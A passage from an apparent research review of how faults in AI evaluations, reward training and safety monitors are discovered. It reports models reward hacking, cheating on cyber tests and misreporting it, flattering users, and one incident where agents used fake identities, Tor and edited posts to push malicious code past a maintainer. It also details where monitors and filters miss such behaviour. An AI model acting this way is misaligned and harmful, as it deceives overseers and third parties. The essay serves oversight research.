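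A stronger criticism is that OpenAI released the update without finding out what the testers' objection meant. Staff could have searched for the conversations where the old and new models differed most in tone and read them side by side. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only sign of the fault before release.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when metrics look good, and to giving spot checks more weight. It also built an automated search for problems that nobody has predicted, in which AI judges look through past conversations for signs that a user's mood soured and then consider whether ChatGPT caused it. This search seems poorly suited to sycophancy, because a flattered user may stay happy throughout.

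### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later fault, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The fault was almost impossible to identify from any one answer, because a single "little goblin" is harmless. The problem was how often the word appeared, which no evaluation or training metric measured.

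The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but staff didn't find this especially alarming.

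Users and staff both noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the words were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had not affected the reward, the figure should have been around 50%.

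The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures. The model then mentioned creatures more often, and some of its outputs became examples for further training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

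OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

People noticed the models' habit of mentioning goblins because they used the models every day and remembered earlier answers. Someone reading a small random sample might have seen one goblin and thought nothing of it. Once a person had identified the suspicious word, a program could count it across millions of answers and compare the rewards, which no reader could have done. But OpenAI didn't find the cause until months after the first count, because staff saw an odd statistic and judged it unimportant.

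### Reasoning that the reward code should not have seen

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and monitors and human reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers try to keep this reasoning from affecting the reward, because if a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

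Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, or practice runs. These episodes involved office work, using graphical interfaces, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

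*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the reward, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

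Redwood Research argues that a person who read 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. About eight of the 100 would have contained reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the error should have taken a few hours of work. It acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but the arithmetic holds under two conditions.

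To find the error, a reader would have needed to see the reward code's input and know that the model's reasoning didn't belong there, since it would otherwise look normal. Ordinary transcripts contain the reasoning whether or not the reward code received it, so someone could have read thousands of them without finding the error.

The rarer error would almost certainly not have appeared in a sample of 100. For such cases, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test in which a program changes only the reasoning in a stored run and checks whether the reward changes.

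OpenAI used software to find the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the company built a system to detect training on reasoning, ran it over earlier training runs and found that some graders had received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the runs. This is one of the clearer successes for machine scanning, which suits faults that people can define exactly in advance.

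The scan showed that the exposure had happened, but the effect of the exposure was harder to determine. OpenAI found no measurable difference in the rewards when graders could see the reasoning. A standard measure of how well reasoning reveals misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

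The review's remaining concern is rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marked down only those, the average reward would barely change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. This would involve about 15 runs in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake). Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at about 3%. It adds that OpenAI's staff or models may have read enough runs to rule out this example, but no public evidence settles the matter.

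### What Anthropic's monitors missed

Anthropic checks its training tasks before use and monitors runs during training. The pre-use check found many faults, including possible reward hacks, but did not catch every problematic task in time. The company also tested a key part of the training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough that staff would have treated them as severe.

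In one case the monitor missed, a model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way to gain a reward, and the monitor classified this as inefficient tool use. In other cases, models completed only the part of a task that would count towards the score. In another, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and the monitor did not reliably catch it, so both layers of oversight had the same weakness.

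The 90% figure also covers only hacks that Anthropic already knew about. To look for unknown misses, or false negatives, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings that included the training monitor and an automated behaviour test. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. Anthropic reports that they "did not observe many important false negatives".

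This kind of reading includes unflagged transcripts, which few published accounts describe anyone checking. But Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts the researchers read, how many of those were randomly selected, or how many misses they found, so "not many" could mean none in a large sample or several in a small one.

A monitoring system can also detect a problem but fail to report it to people. While working inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage of the monitoring system flagged both incidents, but the second stage, which discards about 95% of flags before people see them, did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, although Anthropic wanted to see these incidents too.

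Anthropic had tested the second stage by adding five known bad transcripts to a day's traffic, and four reached the end. Five transcripts are too few to show how often the filter fails, and the company regularly changes the filters without checking how the changes affect detection. If evaluators measure only the first stage, they will count both deletions as successes.

### AISI's monitor for cheating

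AISI used a monitor to measure how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets and probed the testing software for the answer.

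The monitor, itself a language model, read each run's reasoning and actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by checking it against cases that people had already found by hand. AISI doesn't publish the estimate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the results for each model.

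| Model | Runs with detected cheating attempts | Visible reasoning when cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | AISI lacked full access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | AISI lacked full access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | No reasoning at all in 87% of cases |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | Not stated |

AISI treats the percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. This is reasonable if misses outnumber the remaining false alarms, but AISI publishes neither rate. The ranking is less certain than the finding that every model cheated. With hypothetical miss rates of 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40% for Opus 4.7, the true cheating rates would be 14.0% and 15.2%, and the order would change. Miss rates could plausibly differ between models because Opus 4.7 usually wrote no reasoning for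 the action in question, which gave the monitor less evidence.

Like Poolside's LLM judges, the manually found examples cover only the kinds of cheating that people already know about.

AISI also tested whether it could detect cheating by asking the models. They didn't reliably admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some called a forbidden action acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their visible reasoning was not dependable either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action.

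These results support reading the actions themselves. AISI staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results the institute publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. AISI acknowledges that its reviewers can rule out only the cheating they can recognise.

In one case, the first alarm that AISI describes was a security alert, not a flag from the monitor or a reader. Staff had accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model triggered the alert by writing code and running it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

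### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case that followed the same pattern. Seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge in a comparison of two simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

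Over the following hours and days, AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to examine all 122 runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35. Most of the actions were connected to a single line of activity, so they are not 19 independent events.

In the most serious incident, an agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Someone who read only one of those later runs might not have understood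 where the accounts came from.

The alert was triggered because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. A person who read some of the early transcripts could have found the behaviour sooner, since creating fake people to deceive a real maintainer is hard to mistake for normal work on a simulated network.

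Early reading might also have exposed a mistake in the test's instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also left that scope in some runs where they had the information they needed.

People outside AISI recognised part of the attack by examining the code. A maintainer refused to approve it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI doesn't say whether either did so before its own alert. AISI is now building monitors that can flag or block actions during a test, and auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

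## What share of known failures people found by reading

People found between 11% and 42% of the 19 failures in the two tables above by reading, depending on what counts as reading. The 19 failures are well-documented cases, not a representative sample. No published census of evaluation, reward or monitoring faults seems to record how people discovered each one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, come closest to measuring this share. They gathered 19,638 reports that users and developers had filed about 57 evaluation harnesses, and classified 16,560 of them by root cause and by stage of the evaluation. The two most common causes are missing features and gaps in the documentation. Scoring errors make up 8.3%, or roughly 1,400 reports. Some of those probably describe how the person noticed the error, so a researcher could sort them by method of discovery.

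The catalogue by Kirgis and colleagues lists only problems that people identified by analysing logs, so it can't show what share of all known failures people found by reading. They say such findings are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media threads, and call for a public registry of each benchmark's known problems. If the registry also recorded how each problem was found, it would give a much better answer than the count below.

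### A count of the 19 cases

| Discovery route | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected reading | 2 | GPT-4o's sycophancy; the goblin habit |
| Directed reading | 3 | Tau-bench Airline; SWE-bench Verified's strict tests; SWE-Bench Pro at Poolside |
| Machine scan | 1 | OpenAI's graders that could see reasoning |
| Reading was involved, but its role is unclear | 2 | GPT-2's copied summaries; AISI's monitor for cheating |
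| Recomputation or code audit | 4 | Liu's three HAL errors and the tau2-bench re-grades |
| Outside signal | 3 | CORE-Bench; SWE-bench Verified's leaked fixes; AISI's July incident |
| Not stated | 4 | METR's threshold tasks; GPT-2's reversed reward; Anthropic's exposed reasoning; Anthropic's deleted jobs |

Liu found four of the 19 errors in one project with one method. Counting those four as one reduces the total to 16 and raises every share.

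| What counts as reading | Share of 19 cases | Share of 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected reading only | 11% (2) | 13% |
| Undirected or directed reading | 26% (5) | 31% |
| The above, plus human confirmation of machine flags | 32% (6) | 38% |
| The above, plus the two unclear cases | 42% (8) | 50% |

Several of these entries are debatable. GPT-4o's testers felt something was off, but none named sycophancy. In the goblin case, users complained about the model's manner before a researcher suggested checking for the word. A strict count could drop both cases, which would leave none found by undirected reading. The machine scan counts only if OpenAI's staff checked its results, which they probably did.

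The missing information affects the share more than these choices do. Four accounts omit how the fault was found. In two more, CORE-Bench and the leaked fixes, the benchmark's maintainers learned of the fault from someone else, whose method of finding it is unknown. If people had found all six by reading, the share would be 74% (14 of 19).

Both cases of undirected reading involve the style of a chat model's answers, which people can judge from the text alone. No published account credits undirected reading with finding any of the ten test and grader failures. For those failures, a statistic usually gave people the first reason to check.

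### What biases the count

The count includes only faults that somebody found and published, so it overrepresents faults in public benchmarks relative to those in companies' reward models. NIST notes that SWE-bench hosts logs of its leaderboard runs, so outsiders could assess how much the leaked fixes had affected the results.

This bias could raise or lower reading's share. If a researcher notices a broken grader while reading and repairs it right away, the repair may never appear in a paper, and reading will look less useful than it is. But an organisation that checks its systems mainly by reading will tend to miss faults that transcripts don't show, such as double-counted costs, and leaving those faults out of the count makes reading look more successful.

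METR's collection of labelled transcripts suggests how many failures can go unfound. It contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking confirmed by METR's reviewers, and 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but has not reviewed by hand. METR expects about 6% of the benign labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs, though not all of these would be reward hacking. It found the natural examples through a mixture of odd scores, keyword searches, model classification and human labelling, and warns that their frequency is therefore a poor guide to how common the behaviour is.

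Reading also turns up more striking examples. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. The model's code searched the running test for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step needed to time the program, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. A cost column that adds the same figure twice is a less interesting example. Writers who want to show that a benchmark is unreliable therefore have a reason to choose cases with a striking transcript.

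Credit is hard to divide when a statistic points to a problem and a person then reads the transcripts. Poolside's staff opened their runs because the score had jumped, but they had to read the transcripts to explain it. Counting such cases as found by reading raises the share of failures from 11% to 26%. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later check of the company's test runs by both a model judge and people, which found no significant reward hacking. That result can't be credited to either method alone.

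The share also depends on what counts as one failure. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had a model audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported 14,024 major issues. If each issue counted as one failure, machine scanning would have found nearly all known failures, even if many of the reported issues were false alarms.

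With only 19 cases, adding one can also change the shares noticeably. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that automated log analysis exposed a data leak in a scaffold they had tested on tau-bench, after they had paid for the runs. Including that case would raise the number of failures found by machine scan from one to two.

### Automated audits and expert reviewers

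Direct comparisons avoid some of these biases because people and machines examine the same material. Two of these comparisons mainly covered the benchmark's own tasks, so they are more informative about auditing a benchmark than about reading transcripts.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard, a tool that uses a model to find contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had independently re-reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and the researchers divided those revisions into 24 separate issues.

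The best single model identified 13 of the 24 issues exactly. Five models together identified 20 exactly and three more in part. The whole audit cost less than $15. It produced 383 findings, including duplicates, of which 272 matched no expert revision. People sorted through these in under an hour and found five probable inconsistencies that the experts had not corrected.

Experts had missed some faults that were easy to state. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged this. The researchers suggest that the solution's author knew why the samples had to be dropped and so didn't see the gap in the instructions as a problem.

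On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. The authors and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks over several rounds. One instruction specified a recording sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 Hz. The 12 defects show that experts miss some defects, but they can't show how many BenchGuard misses, because the list includes only those it found.

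Wang and colleagues had a better test, because the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed 21 issues without seeing the automated audit. The audit, which in this case also used records of agents' runs, identified 14 of the 21 exactly, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' fix did not cover. The researchers reviewed seven of those by hand and judged eight of the 11 findings to be correct.

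In both comparisons, each side missed faults that the other found. The audits are cheap enough to run on every task, but people still have to discard their false alarms.

### Machine scans of transcripts

In 2025, CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, used a model to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. People confirmed every successful case that it reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found four cases in which a model had looked up the solution online. GPT-5 was responsible for three and o3 for one.

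On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI confirmed seven successful cheats in about 2,490 runs by five models. In two, o3 looked up a newer version of the code. In the other five, o4-mini wrote changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Someone who read 100 of these runs at random would have had about a one in four chance of seeing any of the seven.

CAISI's figures cover cases that the model found and people confirmed. They don't measure how many cases the model missed, and CAISI warns that it may have missed some. They also don't compare the model's performance with that of people reading the same transcripts unaided.

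Cheating can be far more common than this. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used model judges to examine 3,810 passing runs. They counted a violation only when the transcript showed that the agent knowingly exploited the test and that this affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. Claude Fable 5 had at least one violation on 36 of 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (73%). A person who opened a few of those runs would probably have seen a violation.

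The rate fell sharply with the next models, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, although the task sets and test conditions differed. The number of failures people find by undirected reading therefore depends partly on the model.

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, undeserved or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same label on all 31. This result is encouraging, but it excludes the eight runs on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A perfect score on 31 runs is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The researchers examined only passing runs, so the check doesn't cover work that a grader wrongly failed.

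*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners with people on a larger scale. The researchers wrote instructions for detecting four kinds of fault and gave them to two models. People then reviewed 742 transcript labels, drawn from runs the scanners had flagged and runs they had not. The results below are adjusted for how the researchers chose the runs.

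| Fault | Share of faults that GPT-5.4 flagged | Share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged | Share of GPT-5.4's flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 39% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 37% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 62% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 16% |

The results vary so widely that a scanner's success on one kind of fault is a poor predictor of its success on another. Some estimates are also very uncertain. People confirmed only ten cases of broken tools in the sample, and GPT-5.4's true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

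Many of the false alarms came from misunderstandings of how a benchmark works. GPT-5.4 often reported missing software on CORE-Bench as a broken tool, although installing the software is part of the task. On tau2-bench, it flagged the simulated customer's messages as leaked information. Someone who knows the benchmark can dismiss a whole group of such flags at once, but others may accept them.

The comparison treats the human labels as correct, which favours the reviewers. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have missed faults, and that some of the problems the scanners found would have been difficult or impossible for them to find without help. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they labelled these transcripts, which may have increased agreement between the two.

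### METR's test of two methods on the same runs

METR compared directed reading with machine scanning more directly, using runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. For directed reading, staff read the transcripts of runs with unusually high scores. For machine scanning, a monitor based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scanned the transcripts and flagged suspected cheating, which people then reviewed.

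| | The monitor found it | The monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading high scorers found it** | 2 | 1 |
| **Reading high scorers missed it** | 2 | Unknown |

People reading the high-scoring runs found three cases of reward hacking, the monitor found four, and together they found five. A difference of one case is too small to show which method is better, and METR had put little work into the monitor's instructions. But each method missed something the other caught, so METR concluded that its overall count of reward hacking might be far too low.

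The first method also works only where scores can be unusually high. On HCAST, METR's other main set of tasks, many tasks are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1, so a cheating run can get the same score as an honest success. METR relied on a monitor there.

### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between the two methods gives a rough estimate of the unknown number in the table. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

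Of the four hacks that the monitor found, reading high scorers had also found two. If the two methods are independent, this suggests that reading high scorers finds about half of all hacks. It found three, so the total should be about six:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (3 × 4) / 2 = 6

METR had already seen five, which leaves about one that both methods missed. The simple formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

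(3 + 1) × (4 + 1) / (2 + 1) − 1 ≈ 5.7

Neither result is precise. If the methods had shared one find instead of two, with the same totals of three and four, the simple formula would have given 12.

The estimate is probably too low, because the methods are unlikely to be independent. A blatant hack tends to produce an absurd score and leave obvious evidence in the transcript, so both methods are likely to catch it, while both may miss a subtle hack with a believable score. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimate.

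Suppose a set of runs contains 20 hacks, five of them blatant. Reading high scorers catches 60% of the blatant ones, the monitor catches 80%, and neither catches any of the subtle ones. On average, reading finds three hacks and the monitor finds four, with 2.4 found by both. The formula then gives 3 × 4 / 2.4 = 5, which is the number of blatant hacks rather than the total.

METR's work on o3 shows this concern is realistic. Staff found reward hacking among the high-scoring runs in three groups of RE-Bench tasks, so they read every o3 run in those groups. They found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored highly. If the monitor also tends to miss failed attempts, the formula will leave many of them out.

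Both methods also relied on METR's staff to confirm the finds, so a hack that the staff didn't recognise would be missing from both lists. METR notes that recognising a hack can require knowledge of the task and careful reading of the code.

Dependence between the methods can also make the estimate too high, if each method tends to catch hacks the other misses and the overlap is therefore small. This may be true of METR's methods to some extent, since the monitor can notice failed attempts. But an underestimate is more likely, because the methods share reviewers and blatant cases are easy to spot.

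The two manual audits of tau-bench Airline show a different problem with the calculation, which assumes that every flagged task is faulty and that any task on only one list was overlooked by the other team. The audits flagged 25 and 24 tasks, with 20 on both lists. The formula therefore estimates 30 faulty tasks in total, and the teams had flagged 29 between them. But some of the nine tasks on only one list may reflect disagreement about what counts as a fault.

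## Choosing which transcripts to read

Both of METR's methods started from runs that looked suspicious, so neither could show directly how many hacks remained among the other runs. A random sample gives every run the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled runs in which readers find faults is an estimate of the share in the whole set. Directed samples, which readers choose because of a signal such as an odd score, usually turn up more faults per hour, but only where somebody thought to look.

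### What each kind of sample is good for

Reading transcripts at random can turn up faults that nobody has thought of. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the one the grader checked for. A single failure of this kind would not stand out in the statistics.

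*CAVEAT* (2026), a paper on agents that choose products for a user, shows one way to use a random sample of transcripts. The researchers drew 200 runs at random, and one researcher read some of them without a checklist, noting where the agent departed from the user's request. The team then tested each suspected weakness in a controlled experiment. They used the reading to find possible weaknesses, not to measure how common each one was.

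The drawback of random reading is that most transcripts have nothing wrong with them. CAISI warns that spot-checking may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. When Mohl and colleagues labelled a random set of transcripts to develop their scanners, they found so few clear faults that they had to create artificial ones. They calculate that if 10% of transcripts have a fault, people must read about 1,000 to collect 100 examples.

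Directed reading can be far more productive than random reading. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to pick out suspicious questions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had found flaws in 88 of 997 questions, so someone who picked questions at random would find about one flawed question in every 11. On the benchmark where the statistics worked best, out of nine, experts confirmed flaws in 84% of the questions they reviewed. The usual advantage is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

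The results of directed reading don't apply to the runs or questions left out. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine the 40 multiple-choice questions with the highest and lowest accuracy in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark. The experts flagged 21 for revision or removal. We can't infer from this how many of the other 340 questions are flawed.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by dividing the runs into groups and sampling at random within each. Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. To estimate results for the whole set, they gave each transcript a weight:

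weight = number of transcripts in the group / number read from the group

Sampling more heavily from groups of transcripts that are likely to contain faults produces more faults to study than a simple random sample, and still supports claims about the full set. It works only if readers choose at random within each group, so they can't include transcripts they picked because something looked odd.

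### How to split the reading time

No published study seems to have compared different splits between random and directed reading. An even split is a reasonable starting point, because when reading is directed at a task, two or three transcripts are often enough to show that it is broken, and ten more add little. Random reading remains useful for longer, since its results become more precise as the sample grows.

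A new model or grader calls for more random reading, since most of the signals used to direct reading are based on faults that people have seen before. On SWE-bench, for example, only recent models had begun to look up fixes. When a score suddenly jumps, directed reading should come first. If it reveals a fault in the grader, the team should fix the fault before estimating an error rate. Otherwise the estimate will describe a grader the team no longer uses.

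### Signals that justify reading a transcript

#### Tasks that no model passes

Different models tend to make different mistakes, so when they all fail the same task, the task may be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. The tests for one task used a function called "get_annotation", which was not in the instructions. Many valid solutions failed because they had no function with that name.

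A zero score is a weaker sign of a broken task on benchmarks meant to be too hard for current models, because in many cases the model really did fail. If a reference solution passes the grader, the task is at least possible.

#### Tasks that stronger models fail more often

Truong and colleagues explain this signal with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

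P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − z_j)))

where *θ_i* is the model's ability and *z_j* is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so success on any one question should go with a higher total score. If the correlation is negative, the answer key may be wrong, and the models that "fail" may be the ones that got the question right.

The formula assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it measures several, a sound question can produce a negative correlation. With only a handful of models, negative correlations also often occur by chance. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but not enough to justify deleting the question. Truong and colleagues also found that each of their statistics missed some of the flawed questions in GSM8K.

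Readers should look at the models' answers as well as the question and its key. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its format, the question and key will both look fine.

#### Implausibly high scores

An agent that cheats can get a score that honest work would rarely achieve, as Poolside found. Unexpected success on a single task is also a reason to read the transcript. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes, which suggested that it had seen them in training.

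*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) suggests two related signals for choosing transcripts. One is a pass in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. The other is an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones.

#### Unusual length or mix of messages

In a very long run, the agent may be stuck, sometimes because a tool is broken. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which longer and more variable runs often failed. Hard tasks also take longer, so it makes sense to compare a run's length with that of other runs of the same task.

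Very short runs can also reveal refusals that were scored as wrong answers. Mohl and colleagues cite an AISI audit that found a model refusing about 30% of tasks. The model sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so a grader would mark them wrong. A count of message types would make it easy to spot a run with a submission but almost no other tool calls.

Searching for particular words is a less reliable way to find refusals. Dubois and colleagues read some low-scoring cybersecurity runs and found agents refusing steps they called "too dangerous". They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the search missed refusals worded differently.

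#### Runs with no grade

A missing grade can turn into a zero, as it did on HAL. Before anyone cleans the data, a script should count ungraded runs, and a person should read a few to find out why the grader didn't run. Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs at the start of their worked example, which is sensible for studying how agents behave but would hide this kind of fault.

#### Disagreement between judges

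When two LLM judges disagree, the case may be borderline or the grading rule unclear. CAISI used such disagreements to find unclear rules and rewrite them. Reading everything that either judge flags also catches more faults than relying on one judge. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, the two scanners together caught 61% of unclear answer formats, while the better one alone caught 45%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges can make the same mistake.

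#### Results that people are about to use

The transcripts behind a result that will support a publication or release decision are worth reading even if nothing looks odd. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts.

If the result is a comparison, the most useful transcripts are those where the two models got different grades. With one run per task,

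difference in pass rate = (tasks only A passed − tasks only B passed) / all tasks

Tasks that both models passed or both failed don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose A passes 60 of 100 tasks and B passes 55, with 12 tasks passed only by A and 7 only by B. A's five-point lead comes from those 19 tasks, so their transcripts are the place to start. Grading errors on the other tasks could still matter, for example if B deserved to pass a task that both failed.

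### Why to read passing and unflagged runs

People have an obvious reason to investigate a failure, but they rarely complain about an undeserved pass. The audit of tau-bench Airline, for example, looked only for undeserved failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories. Those runs would have counted as successes.

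Passing runs can be tedious to check, because the reader must work out whether the success came from legitimate work. CAISI found it useful to give reviewer models the intended solution and have them flag every success that differed from it. Many flagged runs will be legitimate alternatives, which people can dismiss. CAISI recommends starting with overzealous reviewers like these because false alarms are easier to deal with than missed behaviour.

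Even a reviewer that flags too much misses some cases, and evaluators can estimate how many only by reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to read unflagged transcripts whenever a scanner reports only suspected problems.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI gave only those a deeper review. Software engineers judged 249 of them to be broken, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't report checking a sample of the other 445. If one in ten of those were also broken, the broken share would rise to about 40%. Reading a few dozen of the unflagged tasks at random would have given a rough idea of what the filter had missed.

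The faulty tasks that the initial filter missed may also differ from those it caught. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main problem in flagged tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. If the filter was also weak at spotting lenient tests, the unflagged tasks could contain more of them.

### Two studies of ranking outputs for review

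A team can use software to rank every output and then read from the top, instead of relying on separate signals. Two recent studies test ways of doing this.

#### Using a model's internal signals

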